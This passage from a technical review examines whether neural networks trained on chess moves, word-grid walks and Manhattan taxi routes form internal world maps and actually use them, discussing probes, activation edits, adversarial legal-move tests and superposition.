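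It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other models, or even to the same model with another prompt. In CodeLlama, removing an object from a box suppressed that object more strongly if the box was listed near the one in the question. Two worked examples in the prompt largely eliminated this effect, but it persisted in a Gemma model given the same kind of prompt. Oh and Demberg found the same general procedure in Gemma and Llama models, but the two families carried the information differently inside their attention heads. The largest model in any of these studies has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024, so researchers would have to check current models for the remove tag before predicting that those models will make the same mistakes.

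## When a state can be read out but does not govern the output

The Othello and chess edits worked because the networks used the board that the probes had found. Two studies from 2026 measured both representation and behaviour, and found networks whose behaviour did not match the state they represented. In one, small chess networks made illegal moves although a probe could read the board from their activations. In the other, language models formed a map from a list of words, then failed at tasks that the map should have made easy.

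### An opponent that plays only legal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks with 86 million parameters each, four on each of six sets of games. Three sets consisted of random legal moves (500,000, two million and ten million games). The others contained 500,000 high-quality games, eight million games by the chess program Stockfish, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. For each set, one network learned by next-token prediction and another learned to give equal probability to every legal option. The other two combined these goals with a board probe, so they were also trained to make the board readable from their activations.

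Their test is a game in which the network plays black against a program, the adversary. The adversary makes only legal moves. It succeeds if the network replies with an illegal move or declares the game over too early. The most effective adversary looks one move ahead. For each of its legal moves a, it finds the illegal reply b to which the network gives the highest probability, and it plays the move for which that probability is greatest:

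choose the legal a that maximizes: max over illegal b of M(b | s, a)

Here s is the game so far and M(b | s, a) is the network's probability for b after s and a.

A sound network makes a legal move after every legal game, so a single illegal reply to a legal game disproves soundness. The compression and distinction scores require a threshold ε to decide which continuations a network allows, but this test checks only whether the network's top choice is legal. A failed attack doesn't prove soundness, because the adversary tries only a few of the possible games. Soundness wouldn't establish a world model either, since no adversary could get an illegal move from the street predictor that always reverses the last move.

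On the usual measure, the networks trained on the three largest datasets did very well, making legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in new games. Balogh and Jelasity then played 1,000 games against each network, starting from ten-move openings in its training data. The table shows how often two of the networks, both trained by next-token prediction, broke a rule. The last column covers games that began with 60 random legal moves instead of those openings.

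| How the adversary chooses among its legal moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games | Human games, unfamiliar start |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 67% | 11% | 50% |
| The network's favourite | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| The network's least likely (adversarial detour) | 52% | 7% | 37% |
| Largest error on the probed board | 54% | 6% | 25% |
| Highest probability of an illegal reply | 97% | 39% | 86% |

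The network trained on random games broke a rule in 26% of games when it played on by itself from the same openings. The strongest adversary raised this to 97%, and needed about 50 moves on average. Against this adversary, the network wrongly ended the game in about half of trials and made an illegal move in about 45% (the published figures add up to slightly less than 97%). None of its training games had ended early, so it can't have copied the false endings from the data.

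Adversarial detours were no more effective than random moves at causing errors in this network. A move to which the network assigns low probability does not necessarily lead to an error, so a network that handles detours accurately may still fail against an adversary that searches for errors.

The network trained on human games looked much sounder, but only when its games began from familiar positions. The strongest adversary succeeded in 67% of trials when games began after 20 random moves, 79% after 40, and 86% after 60. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that this network stays close to familiar games because it predicts moves that are good as well as legal, and so concentrates its probability on a few options.

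That concentration also makes the 97% and the 39% hard to compare. If ten pieces can move, a network that predicts random games might give each a probability of about 10%, so a blocked piece becomes its top choice at only 11%. If a network trained on human games gives its top piece 60%, it can give the blocked piece the same 11% and still play a legal move. The test has no explicit threshold, but an illegal move must be more probable than the likeliest legal one, whose probability differs between networks. When Balogh and Jelasity let the networks choose among their four likeliest tokens at each step, the strongest adversary's success against the same human-game network rose from 39% to 65%.

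Some other failures have little to do with chess. Many of the networks trained to give legal options equal probability failed only after about move 150. These networks learn a separate vector for each position in a sequence, and because no training game was longer than that, the vectors for later positions were never trained. A failure there still disproves soundness, but it is weak evidence that the network had lost track of the board.

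### A correct board and an illegal move

Each network had a linear probe that read the 64 squares from its last layer. For the network trained on ten million random games, a probe trained afterwards identified 96% of squares correctly, or 88% excluding the squares it correctly identified as empty. For the version trained together with its probe, both figures rounded to 100%. This more readable board did not make the moves more reliable, however. The strongest adversary broke the jointly trained version in 98% of trials and the ordinary one in 97%.

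Balogh and Jelasity looked for a connection between the probed board and the network's moves in three other ways. In one, an adversary chose whichever legal move caused the largest error in the probe's reading of the board. If the network relied on that board, this attack should have been good at provoking illegal moves, but it was less effective than random play (54% against 67%). The attack did raise the probe's error rate well above its level in ordinary games, so a failure to disrupt the probe doesn't explain the result.

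They also checked whether the illegal moves that this attack produced were legal on the board that the probe had read. If a network is acting on a mistaken board, its moves should be legal on that board. In the network trained on ten million random games, only 14% of the illegal moves were legal on the probed board, and in the version trained with its probe, only 5% were. In 22 of the 24 networks, most of the illegal moves were also illegal on the probed board. The two exceptions had both learned from the small set of high-quality games.

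The last comparison used gradients. For each game, the researchers calculated the direction in which a small change to the last layer's activations would most increase the probe's error, and the direction that would most increase the error in the predicted move. In every network, the two directions were almost at right angles on average. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are also almost at right angles, which weakens this evidence.

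Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has no causal role in most of their networks. However, they didn't edit the board and check whether the moves changed, and their choice to probe the last layer seriously weakens the conclusion. After that layer, a transformer only converts the activations into a score for each token, so no later layer could use the board to work out which moves are legal. Even a network that used its board to choose every move would have finished doing so by then, and the probe would be reading what was left over.

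Earlier edits fit this explanation. Karvonen's single-layer edits to the smaller chess network worked best at the middle layers. With an edit at the last layer, the share of moves that were legal on the new board was barely higher than the 41.0% with no edit. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that edits to the last two layers of an Othello network had no effect on its moves, although the probe was 99.5% accurate there. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks that learn several versions of Othello, tried converting a network's activations from the code for one version into the code for another. This worked throughout the game at any of the first seven layers. At the eighth and last layer, it worked well for the first move and then got steadily worse.

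The layer where an intervention changes the output can be near the end of the network. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) swapped a language model's activations between pairs of similar boards with different best moves, at the position where the model gives its answer. At layer 25 of 28, the swap made the model choose the other board's move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without a swap. Swaps at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. But a swap this late may carry over a move the model has already chosen, and after a swap at a middle layer, later layers can still get information about the original board from the prompt.

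Training a network together with a last-layer probe may even create the problem, because it rewards the network for having a readable board at the last layer, whether or not the board is computed early enough to help choose the move. The board could then be like the running bit in the parity example, which a probe could read but which had no effect on the output.

Another possible explanation is that the networks used the board but hadn't fully learned the rules. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors by type. The most common included attempts to move a piece that couldn't move, for example because it was blocked or the king was in check, and moves such as jumping over a piece or putting the king next to the opposing king. Only an attempt to move a missing piece or an opponent's piece is clear evidence that the network had the board wrong. A player who sees every piece correctly but overlooks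 checks would make many of the same mistakes. Misleading such a player about the board would be a poor way to cause illegal moves, and most of the player's illegal moves would be illegal even on the board they had in mind.

The study establishes that a probe can read the board almost perfectly from a network that an adversary can nearly always force into an error. It doesn't establish that the network makes no use of the board. Another 24 networks with a newer design, LLaMA, were even less sound overall.

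### A map learned from the prompt

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable in a given context if it plays a causal role in the network's response to that context, and inert if it is present but plays no such role. A flexibly deployable representation also plays that role in contexts other than the one that produced it, such as a new task.

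Language models can form maps while reading a prompt. Suppose 16 unrelated words are placed on a four-by-four grid. A walk starts at one word and repeatedly steps to a random neighbour, and the model receives only the resulting list of words. Core Francisco Park and colleagues reported in 2025 that after a long enough list, the model's activations for the words come to resemble the grid, with neighbouring words close together. The model's weights don't change, so the map must come from the prompt.

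Lepori and colleagues reproduced this with four open models (three sizes of Gemma 3, and OLMo 2), using grids and straight lines of 16 or 25 words. They then asked for the next word under two conditions. In the prefilled condition, the list begins the model's own answer, and the model continues it. In the instruction condition, the list is in the user's message, and the model gives the next word in its reply. The only difference in timing is that a few formatting and answer tokens come between the list and the prediction in the instruction condition.

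The models reliably chose a valid neighbour in the prefilled condition but struggled in the instruction condition. The map was just as good in the instruction condition, and if anything slightly better. Longer lists didn't help.

In a harder task, the prompt gave several pairs of words after the walk, all related by the same rule, such as the second word being two steps below the first on the grid. The model then had to apply that rule to a new word. The open models did poorly on most versions and reached about 40% on the four-by-four grid with rules of one or two steps.

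Even 40% accuracy may not require a map. With the one-step rule, naming any neighbour from the walk would be right about a third of the time. With the two-step rule, the grid has only eight possible pairs, which share no words, and six of them appeared in the prompt. Only three words are then in neither the examples nor the question, and one of them is the answer, so picking among them at random would also be right a third of the time.

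Trouble working out the rule from the examples may explain some of the failures, since the models varied, but it can't explain most of them. Lepori and colleagues tested this by listing the coordinates of each word on the grid and then giving the same kind of examples. Accuracy was usually much higher, and some models passed 75% on the four-by-four grid.

When the words appeared again in the examples, their activations reflected the grid less well than during the walk. The model may therefore have failed because little of the map reached the place where it was needed, rather than because the model ignored a good map. The map may have been mostly confined to the activations for the words in the walk.

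Lepori and colleagues also gave the task with the rule to four closed reasoning models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. An answer counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places.

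Written reasoning had no consistent effect. Limiting it made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, but removing it sometimes made Flash much better. Nobody outside the companies can examine these models' activations, so their failures on grids don't show whether they had a map and couldn't use it or never formed one. All four models have since been superseded.

### Copying without a map

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for the results in the prefilled condition, where the models appear to use the map. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the list, a model can predict "bird" when it sees "apple" again. This rule needs no map, and it always gives a valid answer because consecutive words in a walk are always neighbours.

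Arditi tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which gave valid neighbours a total probability of about 90%. Switching off the four attention heads that did most of this copying reduced the probability to about 60%, and switching off 32 copying heads reduced it to about 40%. Switching off 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The picture of the grid remained when the copying heads were off, but disappeared when Arditi switched off a different group of heads, which mix information from each word into the next.

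That mixing could produce the map by itself. Arditi gave each of 16 words a random vector, then added the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this single step, a two-dimensional plot of the vectors showed the grid. The map may therefore be a by-product of the way the model copies. Copying would also explain why a short delay hurts performance so much, because the latest token is no longer a word from the walk when the model has to answer, so the copying rule has nothing to match.

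Others have found signs that the model does use the map. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, deleted the three dimensions that contained most of it, and the probability of a valid next word fell from 89% to 70%. Deleting three random dimensions had no effect. But those dimensions also help to distinguish the words from one another, and a model that copies must distinguish the word it has just read from the others, so the drop could come from losing either the map or that distinction.

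Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, compared walks on a grid with walks around a ring of words. They took two walks that ended on the same word and moved late-layer activations from the grid run into the ring run. The model's preference shifted almost completely to the word's neighbours on the grid, including some that were not its neighbours in the ring walk. This doesn't rule out copying, because the model had seen those neighbours in the grid walk and may already have retrieved them.

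In their other, more informative experiment, they averaged the difference between grid and ring activations over many contexts and added that one direction to new ring walks. This moved the predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. A single average direction can't contain the copied neighbours of each particular word. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and some representation of the overall structure operate in parallel, which seems the most reasonable interpretation so far.

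### Unused or badly used

Even 100% probe accuracy shows only that information is available at one layer after one kind of input, so it can't replace a test of behaviour. The chess networks show that a network can have this information without making reliable moves, and the word grids show that the information may be lost after a few extra tokens. Correct behaviour doesn't show that a network relies on its map either, since copying can produce valid answers while the map contributes little.

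A model's failure also doesn't show that a state is missing or unused. The open language models failed in the instruction condition even though the map was present. A model that gives the wrong word for the two-step rule may have used the map but moved one step too few, and a chess network that fails to respond to a check may still represent every piece on the correct square.

Editing the encoded map while the model attempts the task it fails could distinguish these cases. If a researcher swaps two words on the map and the model's wrong answers change to match, the model was using the map badly. If edits at every layer don't change the answers, but the same edits work on a task the model can do, the model probably doesn't use the map for the task it fails. Neither Balogh and Jelasity nor Lepori and colleagues made such edits.

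Whether an inert map counts as a world model depends on the definition. It can satisfy the basic definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who treat causal use as an additional condition. Lepori and colleagues require a world model to support new uses, so a map that the model can't apply to a new task doesn't qualify, however well a probe can read it.

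## One navigation network judged both ways

Vafa and colleagues drew a street map from the routes of the Manhattan network trained on random walks, and the map was full of impossible streets. Beckmann and colleagues looked for a map inside the same network and edited its activations during tasks that it often fails.

### A code for each intersection

To find out how the network encodes a location, the researchers ran it on its training rides and saved the activations whenever a taxi passed through a given intersection *v*. They averaged these activations to get a vector c_v, then subtracted the overall average c̄:

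u_v = c_v − c̄

This average is the intersection's position code. To read the taxi's location during a new ride, they looked for the intersection whose average was nearest to the current activations. Averaging has much less freedom than a trained probe to compute the location itself, yet at layer 18 it identified the current intersection 99.7% of the time, compared with 98.1% for a linear probe. Accuracy was at least 90% for 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections in the test rides, and 78% for the worst.

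The codes also reflect geography. A linear read-out predicted the latitude and longitude of intersections it hadn't been fitted to, with an R² of 0.988. An untrained network scored about 0.5, so only the improvement over that depends on training. The untrained score may come from the input, which includes each ride's origin and destination, because rides through neighbouring intersections tend to have similar origins and destinations.

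To test whether the network uses the codes, the researchers "teleported" the taxi. Suppose intersections X and T are both one move from the destination, but the taxi has to go east from X and north from T. The network reads an origin, a destination and a single move that brings the taxi to X. At layer 11, the researchers then change the activations h:

h′ = h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

The edit succeeds if the network's top choice is now north. North was the top choice in 93% of 200 scenes, compared with 0% without an edit and 8% with the codes of random intersections. The researchers had chosen the strength of the edit using the same 200 scenes, so their larger run of 24,877 scenes is better evidence. In that run, the edit worked in most scenes for 94% of the 4,202 intersections they could test.

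These scenes are very easy because the taxi has made one move and needs only one more. They show that the network uses position codes to choose moves, but not that it does so reliably late in a long ride, where most of its failures occur.

### Streets between the codes

A map must also include the streets that connect intersections. Beckmann and colleagues applied the network's final conversion to probabilities directly to the average activations at layer 31 and recovered the exact set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. Legal moves identify the exits from an intersection but not where they lead, so the researchers ran two further tests.

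In the steering test, the researchers inserted an intersection's code into a neutral prompt, fed in a move such as "east", and measured which of the 4,516 position codes grew most. The correct next intersection's code grew most for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3%. In the probing test, they trained one linear probe for each of the eight compass directions to predict, from the activations during an ordinary ride, the code of the intersection that a move in that direction would reach. At intersections left out of the probes' training, the predictions were right for 89.2% of legal moves.

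The steering test is better evidence of a mechanism because it relies on the network itself to compute the next intersection. A probe could get many streets right from geography alone, since the codes contain latitude and longitude, and "one block north" usually identifies the right place in a city built largely on a grid.

The two tests give conflicting results for other networks. In a smaller network that the researchers followed through training, the top-five score on the steering test fell from 59% to 32% between 30,000 and 300,000 updates, while the probing score rose from 72% to 83%. Beckmann and colleagues trust the probing test more, because they suspect that the steering prompt becomes too artificial for a network that has learned to rely on many past positions. If they are right, the steering test, which is the more convincing of the two, gives a clear result only for the large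 random-walks network.

### Locating the taxi and heading for the goal

The network could work out the taxi's location from the full list of moves or from the locations it has already worked out. To find out which, the researchers removed the position information that the latest token could read from earlier tokens. On rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of the decoded location fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Accuracy was 60.0% when they left only the most recent earlier position intact, and 91.7% when they left the last six. Removing the codes for the past moves instead had almost no effect.

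The network therefore relies heavily on the taxi's recent positions. But it can't just add one move to the previous position each time. A position computed at one layer is available to the next token only at later layers, so the network can make at most 18 such updates in a row by layer 18, and rides have up to 99 moves. Reading several past positions at once may help the network get around this limit, but the experiments don't establish the exact procedure.

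Knowing the location and the legal moves isn't enough to reach a destination. For that, the network has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. They sorted rides into 16 groups by the direction of the destination, averaged the activations in each group, and combined the averages μ_b into two axes:

v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b  and  v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

Here θ_b is the direction for group b. Together the axes form a plane, and the angle of the current activations within that plane gives the direction to the destination, with a median error of 18°. When the researchers set the angle themselves, the taxi headed in the chosen direction over the next 12 moves, again with a median error of 18°. When they removed the plane, the taxi usually failed to reach distant destinations:

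| Distance to destination at the start (moves) | 3–6 | 7–11 | 12–17 | 18–32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives, compass intact | 100% | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| Arrives, compass removed | 68% | 54% | 38% | 23% |
| Arrives, random plane removed | 100% | 100% | 98% | 94% |

Even without the compass, at least 99.5% of moves were legal. Driving legally and finding the destination therefore depend on different parts of the network's activations.

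This is a fairly crude way to navigate. A compass points straight at the destination whether or not a street goes there, and none of the experiments shows the network searching its map for a route. Beckmann and colleagues say they have not shown that the network uses the geographic layout in its position codes. Still, the method can work well. The network was trained on random walks, and its own routes also wander, averaging 3.7 times the shortest length in one experiment. Changing the activations along a single direction reduced this to 1.3 times for rides that ended at the destination, and the share of such rides fell only from 95% to 89%.

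### How a wrong intersection takes over

The network's map seems too good to be the cause of the illegal moves. Beckmann and colleagues trace them instead to the way the network stores its position codes.

A space with 1,600 dimensions has room for at most 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. The network has 4,516 position codes and also needs space for everything else it computes. Only 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation among the codes, so the codes have to overlap. The average angle between a code and its nearest neighbour is 48°. Researchers call this way of storing codes superposition, and its disadvantage is that activating one code partly activates others.

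Suppose the activations contain the true intersection's code with strength w, plus some noise. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the true code and a wrong one, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The true intersection then gets a score of w + n_T and the wrong one gets cw + n_W, where n_T and n_W are the contributions of the noise. The wrong intersection has the higher score if:

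n_W − n_T > (1 − c)w

If c is 0.65 and w is 500, a wrong intersection overtakes the true one only when the noise favours it by more than 175. If w drops to 200, anything above 70 is enough. A wrong intersection is therefore more likely to overtake the true one when the signal for the true position is weaker or the noise is greater.

The signal tends to be weaker when the destination is far away, and noise increases as the ride goes on. Under conditions like those in training, this does little harm. The signal becomes much weaker when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is at least 20 moves from its destination. The network had almost no practice with this situation because no training ride had more than 100 moves. After 60 moves, a random walk has at most 40 left, and it will rarely end 20 moves away.

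The reconstructed street map came from routes between random pairs of intersections, which were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in rides like those in training. When Beckmann and colleagues generated rides between random pairs, the taxi reached its destination on 81% of them and made an illegal move on 8.5%. Over half of the unsuccessful rides therefore involved no illegal move, and many ran out of moves. States that were both late in the ride and far from the destination made up 5.4% of all states but accounted for 57% of the illegal moves. In rides like those in training, they made up 0.1% of states.

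The table compares harmless mistakes about the location with two kinds of mistake that led to illegal moves. The values are medians, and an overlap of 1 means the true and wrong intersections have the same legal moves.

| | Strength of true signal | Cosine between true and wrong codes | Overlap in legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless slip | 360 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Harmful slip | 244 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
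| Full corruption | 171 | 0.08 | 0 |

Harmful slips accounted for 25% of the illegal moves and full corruption for 29%. In another 24%, the true intersection still had the highest score, but codes for other intersections were also active and promoted moves that were legal only there. A further 16% came late in rides where a signal to give up and stop was also active.

Interventions support this account. When the researchers weakened the position signal and added noise in states where the network had the right location, the network began to choose illegal moves. Restoring the signal just before an illegal move reduced the probability of illegal moves by 56% for harmful slips and 75% for full corruption. The researchers also pushed the activations towards a particular wrong intersection. At the highest strength, the network's top choice became illegal in 48% of cases, and each of these moves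 was legal at the wrong intersection. In the chess networks of the previous section, by contrast, most illegal moves were also illegal on the board that the probe had read.

Overlap between similar codes explains only some of the failures. Full corruption was the largest category, accounting for 49% of illegal moves in the detour test. In these cases, the wrong code is almost at right angles to the true one, and Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge that they go beyond superposition. The more general cause seems to be the weak position signal. Changing only the destination from a nearby intersection to a distant one weakened the signal in 87% of cases, which suggests that the network learned to weaken it, though the researchers don't know what purpose this serves.

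### Similar codes for similar exits

Most mistakes about location do no immediate harm because of how the network arranges its codes. On the four-corner street, corners 2 and 3 both allow E and W. If a network confuses them, its next move will still be legal, but if it confuses corner 1 with corner 4, it may drive off the end. A network with limited space should therefore give similar codes to corners 2 and 3 and very different codes to corners 1 and 4.

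The Manhattan network does something like this. The researchers sorted intersections into 104 groups with identical sets of legal moves and averaged the codes in each group. For 91% of intersections, the code was closest to its own group's average. Noise is most likely to promote a code close to the true one, so the wrong intersection often has the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, where an affordance is an action that a situation allows.

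The benefit doesn't last long by itself. A network that mistakes corner 2 for corner 3 can still go E legally, but it will then place the taxi at corner 4 when it is really at corner 3, and those corners have different legal moves. To keep choosing legal moves reliably, it has to correct the mistake. The Manhattan network does so with the help of the earlier positions it can still read. In rides between random pairs, a wrong intersection had the highest score at 1.5% of steps, and the network recovered the right location within five moves in about two thirds of those cases.

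Earlier work on networks trained on Othello treated the grouping of states by their legal next moves as evidence against a world model. In the Manhattan network, this grouping coexists with codes that distinguish nearly every intersection. The grouping probably didn't arise as a protection against errors. In the smaller network that the researchers followed through training, it was already strong when few intersections were reliably distinguishable, and it later weakened slightly. The simplest explanation is that the network learned the legal moves first. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the protection also helps preserve the grouping during training, but testing this would require a comparable network without it.

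### Why the compression score was low

Vafa and colleagues took the low compression score as a sign that the network often treats two routes to the same state as if they led to different states. Reading the location from the activations at the end of each route checks this directly.

Beckmann and colleagues decoded the intersection from the network's activations for 146 pairs of routes. The result was correct for both routes in every pair, yet 94 pairs failed the compression test. The failures must therefore have started later, during the continuations. In the experiment where the score fell as the destination moved farther away, the activations at the end of both routes still gave the correct intersection in 419 of 420 cases. The continuations often reached the conditions in which the position signal becomes weak, and about 28% of 21,000 sampled continuations included an illegal move.

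The low score therefore mostly measures how reliably the network tracks the taxi over long rides. This is still relevant to whether the network has compressed the past into a state. In a DFA, the route no longer matters once the state is known. In the Manhattan network, two routes can give the same decoded intersection but different signal strengths, because the signal is weaker after an unlikely series of moves. Later tokens can also attend to token positions from before the routes met. A strict test of compression should count any effect of these differences on the output as a failure.

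### What the repair achieves

To confirm their explanation, the researchers repeated the tests while reinforcing the position signal. After each move, they worked out the taxi's true location and added that intersection's code to the layer 11 activations. The last column gives the share of failures this eliminated.

| Test | No edit | Reinforced | Failures eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs: rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
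| Detours: rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The improvement shows that the later layers can use a correct position when it is strong enough. It is large for illegal moves on rides between random pairs, but most failures in the other two tests remain. Those failures could still come from poor localization, since an edit of fixed strength at a single layer may be too weak to overcome the noise. The detour test also counts a ride as a failure if it stops in the wrong place, as about 11% of rides did without the edit. Because the experiment leaves most of the detour failures unexplained, it can't show that poor localization causes all of them.

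The researchers also give the reinforced network the right answer at every step, which it wouldn't have in actual use. By itself, the network still makes illegal moves, so it hasn't recovered Manhattan under Vafa and colleagues' definition, even if it contains a map that it can't use reliably. The functional verdict is also the one that matters to a passenger who wants directions.

Beckmann and colleagues object to inferring from bad routes that the network's internal map is incoherent, though they don't dispute the outputs. Their evidence on this point is strong. The 2024 control with mislabeled turns couldn't rule out the possibility that the network represents the streets correctly but temporarily gets the taxi's location wrong.

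Vafa and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Notes on one of Vafa's talks, *AI World Models (Keyon Vafa)*, describe his tests as a functional approach, separate from mechanistic work, which evaluates a model's inner workings. On that view, they could accept every internal finding and keep their verdict on the outputs. They could also point out that the researchers needed the true street plan to extract the map, because they used it to label each activation with an intersection. Nobody has yet used this method to map an unmapped city.

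### Networks with a poor map

The two approaches agree about the networks trained on shortest paths and noisy shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues applied their internal measurements, which they call mechanistic indicators, to all three of the original networks:

| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
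| Intersections where teleportation usually works | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Legal moves that the street probes follow correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with exactly the right legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Median error when steering the compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Compression score | 0.101 | 0.054 | 0.524 |
| Arrivals with adversarial detours | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

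The first row and the 2024 results can both be right because the two studies measured different things. In the 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues, a linear probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the shortest-paths network and 92% in the noisy one. Those figures are averages over examples, so an intersection that many taxis pass through counts many times. The new indicator counts each intersection once and requires 90% accuracy there. A read-out that was right 85% of the time at every intersection would score 85% on the average and 0% on the indicator.

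The result also depends on how the activations are read. When Beckmann and colleagues tried both methods on the shortest-paths network, a trained probe was right 92.3% of the time, in line with the 2024 result, but the nearest average was right only 53.9% of the time. A probe can learn to ignore variation unrelated to location, which a distance to an average can't do. The taxi's location is therefore mostly decodable even in this network, and the 12.7% alone is a poor reason to say it lacks a map.

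The other rows are better reasons. The legal moves and the streets are mostly missing or hard to read, and the position codes have much less influence on the network's choices. In the shortest-paths network, editing with the probe's directions was even less effective than editing with the averages (20.5% against 35.5%), although the probe was much better at reading the location. The teleportation test may be somewhat unfair to these networks, because its two-move rides would be rare in data where the average ride has about 38 turns. That objection doesn't apply to the street probes, which used ordinary rides.

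The goal compass, however, works in all three networks. The shortest-paths network apparently learned to head towards its destination without learning most of the streets. This would explain how it can give excellent directions on familiar kinds of trips but fail after a single detour.

### Asking about separate capacities

Beckmann and colleagues propose asking about a network's capacities for "world modeling", such as representing streets, tracking the taxi, identifying legal moves and heading for the goal, instead of asking whether it has a world model. The shortest-paths network is a good argument for this approach. Answering "no" would be roughly right about its map but would leave out the compass that makes it useful.

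The capacities can also develop at different times. After 3,000 updates, the smaller random-walks network's indicators already gave the exact legal moves for 98% of intersections, and its compass had a median error of 21°, but only 22% of intersections were decodable with at least 90% accuracy. That share rose to 71% after 10,000 updates and 99.6% after 300,000. Success in the detour test rose from 29% at 10,000 updates to 77% at 300,000. These results come from a single training run, so the order may not be general.

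Comparing networks also shows that one can navigate better than another without having a better map. The two smaller networks that Teoh and colleagues trained on random walks made fewer illegal moves than the large one, although their internal maps were about as good. The smaller networks tracked the taxi more reliably, perhaps because they were trained for longer. A wrong intersection scored highest at 0.56% of steps in one and 0.24% in the other, compared with 1.52% in the large network.

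The proposal could be used to excuse any failure, because when a network with a map gives bad directions, one can always say that it located the taxi badly. The indicators partly guard against this because a network can fail them, as the shortest-paths networks did. But Beckmann and colleagues have tested them on only five networks, all trained on the same city, so their claim that the decoding indicator separates good networks from bad ones needs testing elsewhere.

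Separating a map from the ability to locate oneself on it is also harder in a network than in a car. A paper map exists whether or not anyone is reading it. The network's map consists of the average activations at each intersection, and the researchers computed those averages from rides like the ones in training, where localization nearly always works. "A good map with occasional localization errors" is a reasonable description of the results, but the map and the localization involve the same activations.

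### Structural match and exploitation

Beckmann and colleagues also argue that the network meets two conditions philosophers have proposed for representing a world. The network's internal structure must match the world's, and the network must exploit that match.

A structural match pairs internal items v with things in the world f(v) so that relations carry over:

V(v₁, v₂) if and only if H(f(v₁), f(v₂))

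For the taxi, the internal items are position codes and the things in the world are intersections. H could be "a street leads east from the first intersection to the second", and V could be "after the move E, the first code activates the second". The steering test checks roughly whether H and V match.

A match alone proves little, because almost any structure matches many others under some pairing. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argued in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that a match can help determine what something represents only if the system uses it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, splits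 this requirement in two, so that the system's processing has to be sensitive to the internal relations and its success has to depend on how well those relations match the world.

Beckmann and colleagues cite teleportation as their evidence of exploitation. It clearly shows that the network uses individual position codes. But Williams asks for sensitivity to relations between the internal items, and notes that a well-known study of editing facts in a language model didn't test for this. Teleportation has the same limitation. It replaces one code with another and checks the next move, and the network could pass that test even if it had no record of which intersections are connected. The steering test and the look-back experiment together are better evidence. The steering test shows that a code and a move usually activate the code of the next intersection, and the look-back experiment shows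 that the network depends on earlier positions to find the current one.

It is harder to say whether the network's success depends on the match, partly because that depends on what counts as success. Williams argues that training determines this, so a network trained only to predict the next token succeeds when it predicts probable tokens, not when it represents the world correctly. For random walks, predicting probable tokens and representing the streets correctly are nearly the same, since every legal street is a probable continuation at some point and no illegal one ever is. They differ for shortest paths, where many legal turns are very improbable. The network trained on shortest paths predicts such paths well despite representing the streets poorly, so success at that task can't require an accurate street plan.

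The published edits change only the taxi's location on the map. A more direct test would change a street on the map inside the random-walks network, so that going east from some intersection activates the code for a different intersection than usual. If the network then tracked the taxi along the altered street and predicted the legal moves at the new location, it would be using the connection between the two codes as well as the codes themselves.
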